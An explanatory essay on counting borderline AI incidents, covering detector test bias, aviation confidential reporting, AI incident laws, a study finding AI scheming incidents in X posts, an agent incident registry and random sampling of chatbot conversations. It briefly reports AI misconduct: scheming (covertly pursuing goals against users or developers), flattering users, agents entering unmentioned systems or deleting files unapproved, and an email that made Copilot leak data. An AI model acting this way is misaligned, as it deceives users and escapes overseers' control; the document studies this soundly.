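Suppose a company builds a detector that flags worrying chatbot conversations for a person to review, and it flags 95% of the clear-cut harms in the example but 40% of the borderline events. If the company tests it on the 22 recorded incidents, it should flag about 20 of them, or 90%. Among all 10,100 events, it would flag 95 clear-cut harms and 4,000 borderline events, or 41% of the total. The detection rate for each type is the same in both settings, but the test result is higher because the recorded incidents are mostly clear-cut harms, which the detector is more likely to flag.

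The company can also make the opposite error. If it checks for false alarms only on conversations about recipes and train times, it won't learn how often the detector flags a blunt but sensible reply about somebody's debts.

The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search incident databases agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. The researchers included partial matches in the test, which made it harder than a test on obvious cases. But all of the cases were AIID records, and the software normally worked from only short descriptions written by editors. The test is a fair one for a tool that searches the AIID, but it would be a poor guide to how well the software could find borderline conduct in a company's raw conversations.

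A company could instead report results separately for clear-cut and borderline cases, but it would need many more borderline cases than the records contain. If the detector flags one of the two borderline cases in the example, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on borderline conduct runs from about 1% to 99%.

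## Ways to collect borderline cases

A company that wants to test its detector on borderline conduct needs cases that nobody picked for being newsworthy, but it doesn't need all of them. If staff review one conversation in 500, chosen at random, each problem they find represents about 500 in the whole set. This works even when an unclear case has only a small chance of being found, but somebody has to know that chance, and nobody does for most ways of collecting incidents.

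### Confidential reports in aviation

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected accounts of unsafe situations from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence, so people have less to fear from reporting to it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year.

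People who report get two kinds of protection. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. The FAA also agrees not to fine reporters or suspend their certificates, even if it finds that they broke a rule, provided they did so unintentionally and filed within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of qualification, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

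These terms can turn doubt into a reason to report. A pilot might think there is a one-in-ten chance that she entered a runway without clearance. Filling in the form takes her half an hour, and it could save her from a suspension if she did. For the man with the failed café, doubt about the chatbot's part instead reduced his chance of gaining anything from speaking up.

The pilot also doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or broke a rule. In 2023, for example, NASA sent out an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, a problem that would have given a newspaper little to report. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but it accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather and said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

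Many near misses aren't borderline cases. If two airliners pass within 100 metres of each other, they have plainly come too close, even if everyone lands safely. A near-miss reporting system mainly collects events that did little or no harm. Whether it also collects unclear cases depends on its rules and on what people gain from reporting.

Nobody knows what share of unsafe situations pilots report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA notes that people may be more inclined to file if an incident seems severe, and warns that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". The NASA Office of Inspector General also called the system unsuitable for statistical comparisons of safety over time. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA's *Business Rules* says that fewer than 20% of reports enter the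 searchable database, so an unclear event has to pass a second selection after somebody reports it.

The system is still very useful for finding hazards. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper on the ASRS model, presents confidential reports as a complement to mandatory reporting and statistical monitoring.

### Adapting the model to AI

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They set out seven choices for designing a system for AI but don't recommend a single design. The choices are what the system is for, who reports and to whom, which types of incident it covers, how close an event must have come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

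A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. People who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a mistake, so Wei and Heim suggest that learning from incidents and holding companies to account may need separate systems. Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as death or serious injury. Voluntary reporting can add near misses and known weaknesses, which are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

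Their definition of a near miss covers any event that could have caused harm but didn't, so a robot that stops itself could count. This is broader than the near-harm rule of the AI Incident Database (AIID). They also want channels for reporting weaknesses that haven't yet led to an event, much like what the AIID calls issues. But a wider definition can't help if nobody recognises that something went wrong. Pilots train for years to know what a safe landing looks like, whereas the man with the café thought for months that he was getting good advice.

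Wei and Heim note that consumers mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll about product problems, 81% of those who had reported one told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A reporting button inside a chatbot would therefore probably collect more borderline cases than a government website. The company would still decide what to do with them, and Wei and Heim note that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred.

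With enough reporting channels, researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents they are missing. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems, which supplemented their main source with at least ten others. But a bird strike is usually easy to recognise afterwards, so the same approach might work much less well for a chatbot that flatters its users.

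AI companies may also be less willing to cooperate than airlines have been. The American railway regulator copied the ASRS, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no unions to help run a scheme. The FAA's main incentive, protection from punishment, would not matter to most chatbot users, who have no licence to lose, though it might matter more to an engineer who noticed a problem at work.

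### What the law requires

Laws could require reports from people who would rather stay silent. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents" involving AI systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in healthcare or critical infrastructure. Providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risks have a similar duty. The threshold is much higher than the AIID's, because an incident must lead to an outcome such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

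*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. Wei and Heim note that companies may send an incomplete report first and add details later, which should help when the cause is still unclear. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

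Outsiders may learn little from these reports. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

Two American states have narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and, from 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to a few companies that develop the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the reportable events as catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. They found no requirement for public disclosure in either law.

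A loss of control could be a borderline case. If an AI agent enters a computer system that its user never mentioned, it may have escaped the company's control, or it may have followed a badly worded instruction. The company would have to decide which, and a cautious company might decide differently from a defensive one. The other thresholds mostly select harm that is both grave and easy to recognise, and the café owner's $60,000 loss falls far short of a catastrophe.

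Companies have exploited unclear thresholds before. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that, when questioned by the US road safety regulator, denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key.

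A duty to report can avoid some of these arguments if it depends on something observable. The American rules on automated-vehicle crashes, for example, depend on whether the driving system was on, not on who was at fault. A similar rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent deletes more than 1,000 files without approval, whether or not the owner minded. Wei and Heim explain that China's 2023 rules make providers of generative AI report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. The duty to report illegal content covers replies that hurt nobody, but only if they break the law.

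### Searching what users post

Some users already publish their conversations with AI systems. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors searched the social network X for such posts to find cases of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to those wishes.

Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, researchers collected 3,391,950 posts. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear, and included either an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then removed those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.

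A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these posts from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, under much stricter instructions. When two scores seemed plausible, it had to choose the lower. When a post could describe either scheming or an ordinary error, it had to assume an error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

A post had to score at least 5 to count as an incident. It scored 3 if it included some evidence but an innocent explanation was at least as likely, and 4 if the behaviour was unusual but the evidence was incomplete, the context was unclear or an innocent explanation was still plausible. Informed people could disagree about these cases, which were collected but left out of the total. Leaving them out makes sense for researchers who want convincing examples, but the total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents,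 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off one point higher would have left only 182.

Two experts who scored 52 test posts reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Claude's scores agreed slightly better with the experts' consensus (0.77). The researchers had chosen the posts to include both examples of scheming-related behaviour and posts they thought showed none. Agreement might be lower on posts near the cut-off.

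This method finds events that the press ignores. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. But somebody has to notice the behaviour, find it strange enough to post, and be free to share it. People on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, and many companies forbid employees to publish their work. A user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to post about it as a problem.

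It is also unknown how many conversations users had in total, including those they didn't post about. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incidents may have increased because AI systems behaved worse, people used agents more, or users became more likely to report what they saw.

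### A registry of agent failures

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, company disclosures, court records and news reports for failures involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates and merged them into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a source that a curator could retrieve and a passage from it that supports the claim.

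The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. By this test, most of its records describe no realised harm.

| How the event became public | Realised harm | No realised harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 92 | 18 | 110 |
| Failure without an attacker | 87 | 5 | 92 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 2 | 197 | 199 |
| Research demonstration | 3 | 83 | 86 |
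| Total | 184 | 303 | 487 |

Of these 303 unrealised records, 280 come from people who disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, so the total is not evidence that the registry has solved the problem of borderline conduct. In one, researchers showed that a carefully written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Both what happened and the AI system's part in it were clear, and the absence of a victim only made the event less severe. The other 23 records are attacks, attempts or failures that became public in other ways.

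The registry is more helpful on doubts about what the AI system did. Curators assigned each event to one of four roles, for example that the agent acted or that a person acted on its output, and flagged 113 records in which the choice is debatable. Because the registry keeps these records instead of dropping them, readers can check how much they affect the results. Of the 380 records in which curators decided that the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm. Without the debatable ones, the figure is 32%. When Kumar and colleagues reassign the debatable records to lower or raise the figure as much as possible, it ranges from 27% to 42%.

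The flag can't correct for events that never became public, and Kumar and colleagues stress that their counts don't measure risk. In their main analysis of 336 records, 24% involved realised harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of those records, none with realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Sources also seldom report safeguards that worked. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first person's answers, so the study has no independent measure of agreement.

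The café case would probably not qualify, because a record must involve a feature specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. Ordinary chatbot advice usually involves neither, however persuasive it is.

### Drawing a random sample

With a random sample, the people collecting cases don't wait for anyone to complain. NASA tried something similar when it designed the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a survey meant to measure the rates that the ASRS could not. Sampling individual flights would have been ideal, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) explains that this wasn't feasible, so the team sampled pilots.

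The airline survey drew on a pool of 52,570 pilots and aimed for 8,000 completed questionnaires a year, according to the National Academies. The team left out any pilot it couldn't match to a telephone number. It surveyed a total of 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004, according to SpaceNews.

Even so, a few pilots could dominate the answers about rare events. National Academies reviewers found that 240 pilots had reported 928 landings while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway, but 20 of those pilots had reported 497 of them. Some gave suspiciously round numbers, such as 100, 80 and 50. Nextgov's *Air Safety Survey Back to Drawing Board* (2009) reports that protecting pilots' identities also made it harder to account for several pilots reporting the same event.

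GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), an audit for Congress, explains that the project never became the permanent monitor NASA had intended. The National Research Council advised against using the project's results to assess air safety, but still considered surveys a sound way to estimate rates and trends of safety events. This survey, however, depended on pilots' memories and on a sample that excluded some pilots.

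An AI company may already have a record of every conversation, which is an advantage NASA lacked. Suppose users have a million conversations about money with a chatbot in one month. The company draws 2,000 at random and removes names and other identifying details. Five financial advisers independently read each one and vote on whether the chatbot's advice was a failure. If two or three vote that it was, the company labels the conversation "disputed".

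| Votes for "failure" | Label | In the sample | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Acceptable | 1,956 | 978,000 |
| 2 or 3 | Disputed | 40 | 20,000 |
| 4 or 5 | Failure | 4 | 2,000 |

Every conversation had the same one-in-500 chance of review, whether its advice was very bad, questionable or unremarkable, so each one in the sample represents 500. The uncertainty in the estimates is easy to calculate. The 95% confidence intervals for the month are about 14,000 to 27,000 disputed conversations and about 500 to 5,000 failures.

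The "disputed" label prevents a misleading total. Suppose three advisers voted for failure in 22 of the 40 disputed conversations and two did in the other 18. Under majority rule, the company would have counted 26 failures and estimated 13,000 for the month. Readers would not know from that figure that 11,000 of the supposed failures had split the advisers three to two. The company could instead publish the votes, so that readers could apply a stricter or more lenient standard.

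Five raters are too few to show how divided a profession is. If advisers in general were evenly split over a reply, a random five would still vote 5–0 or 4–1 in either direction about 38% of the time, and those conversations would get a confident label by chance. Some disagreement may also come from vague instructions or tired raters rather than a real difference of opinion, and either could partly explain why the clinicians who judged OpenAI's replies disagreed.

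### Costs and limits of sampling

If five advisers each read the same 2,000 conversations at three minutes per conversation, they would need 500 hours in total. That is manageable for a large company if the conduct is common, but rare harms need much larger samples. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a clear-cut harm, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 2,000 contains none. To find ten on average, the company would have to draw 100,000 conversations, which would take the five advisers a total of 25,000 hours to read.

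Software can reduce the work if it flags conversations for the company to sample more heavily. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of the million conversations, including 90 of the 100 that led to a clear-cut harm. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the other 990,000. They should find about nine of the harms in the flagged group, each representing ten. The unflagged sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of the other ten harms. If it did include one, that case would represent 990 and greatly inflate the estimate. Each conversation's chance of being selected is still known, but if the detector misses unclear cases, the estimate for them depends on a few cases found by chance.

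A random sample of conversations also shows what the chatbot did, but not what happened next. Reviewers might read one of the café owner's conversations and see only a friendly reply. To find a problem that builds up over four months, the company would have to sample people, as NASA did, and then read everything each of them had written. It might also have to ask them afterwards whether they had lost money, and even then it couldn't be sure that the chatbot was the reason.

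Sampling users' conversations would be a serious intrusion. People tell chatbots about their debts, marriages and illnesses, and removing a name may not hide who they are if they mention their employer and home town. A company could ask for consent, but the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. If a tenth of all users refuse but half of those with large debts do, the sample will contain too little of the advice that could hurt people most. Removing more details would protect users better but leave raters with less to judge, so they may disagree about more conversations.

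The method also relies on the company to include every product, keep the records and publish the results even when they are unflattering. The company may hesitate to publish thousands of "disputed" replies that a litigant could quote as failures. An outside body could check the work by randomly choosing the accounts itself after the month ends, when the company can no longer change how its chatbot behaved.
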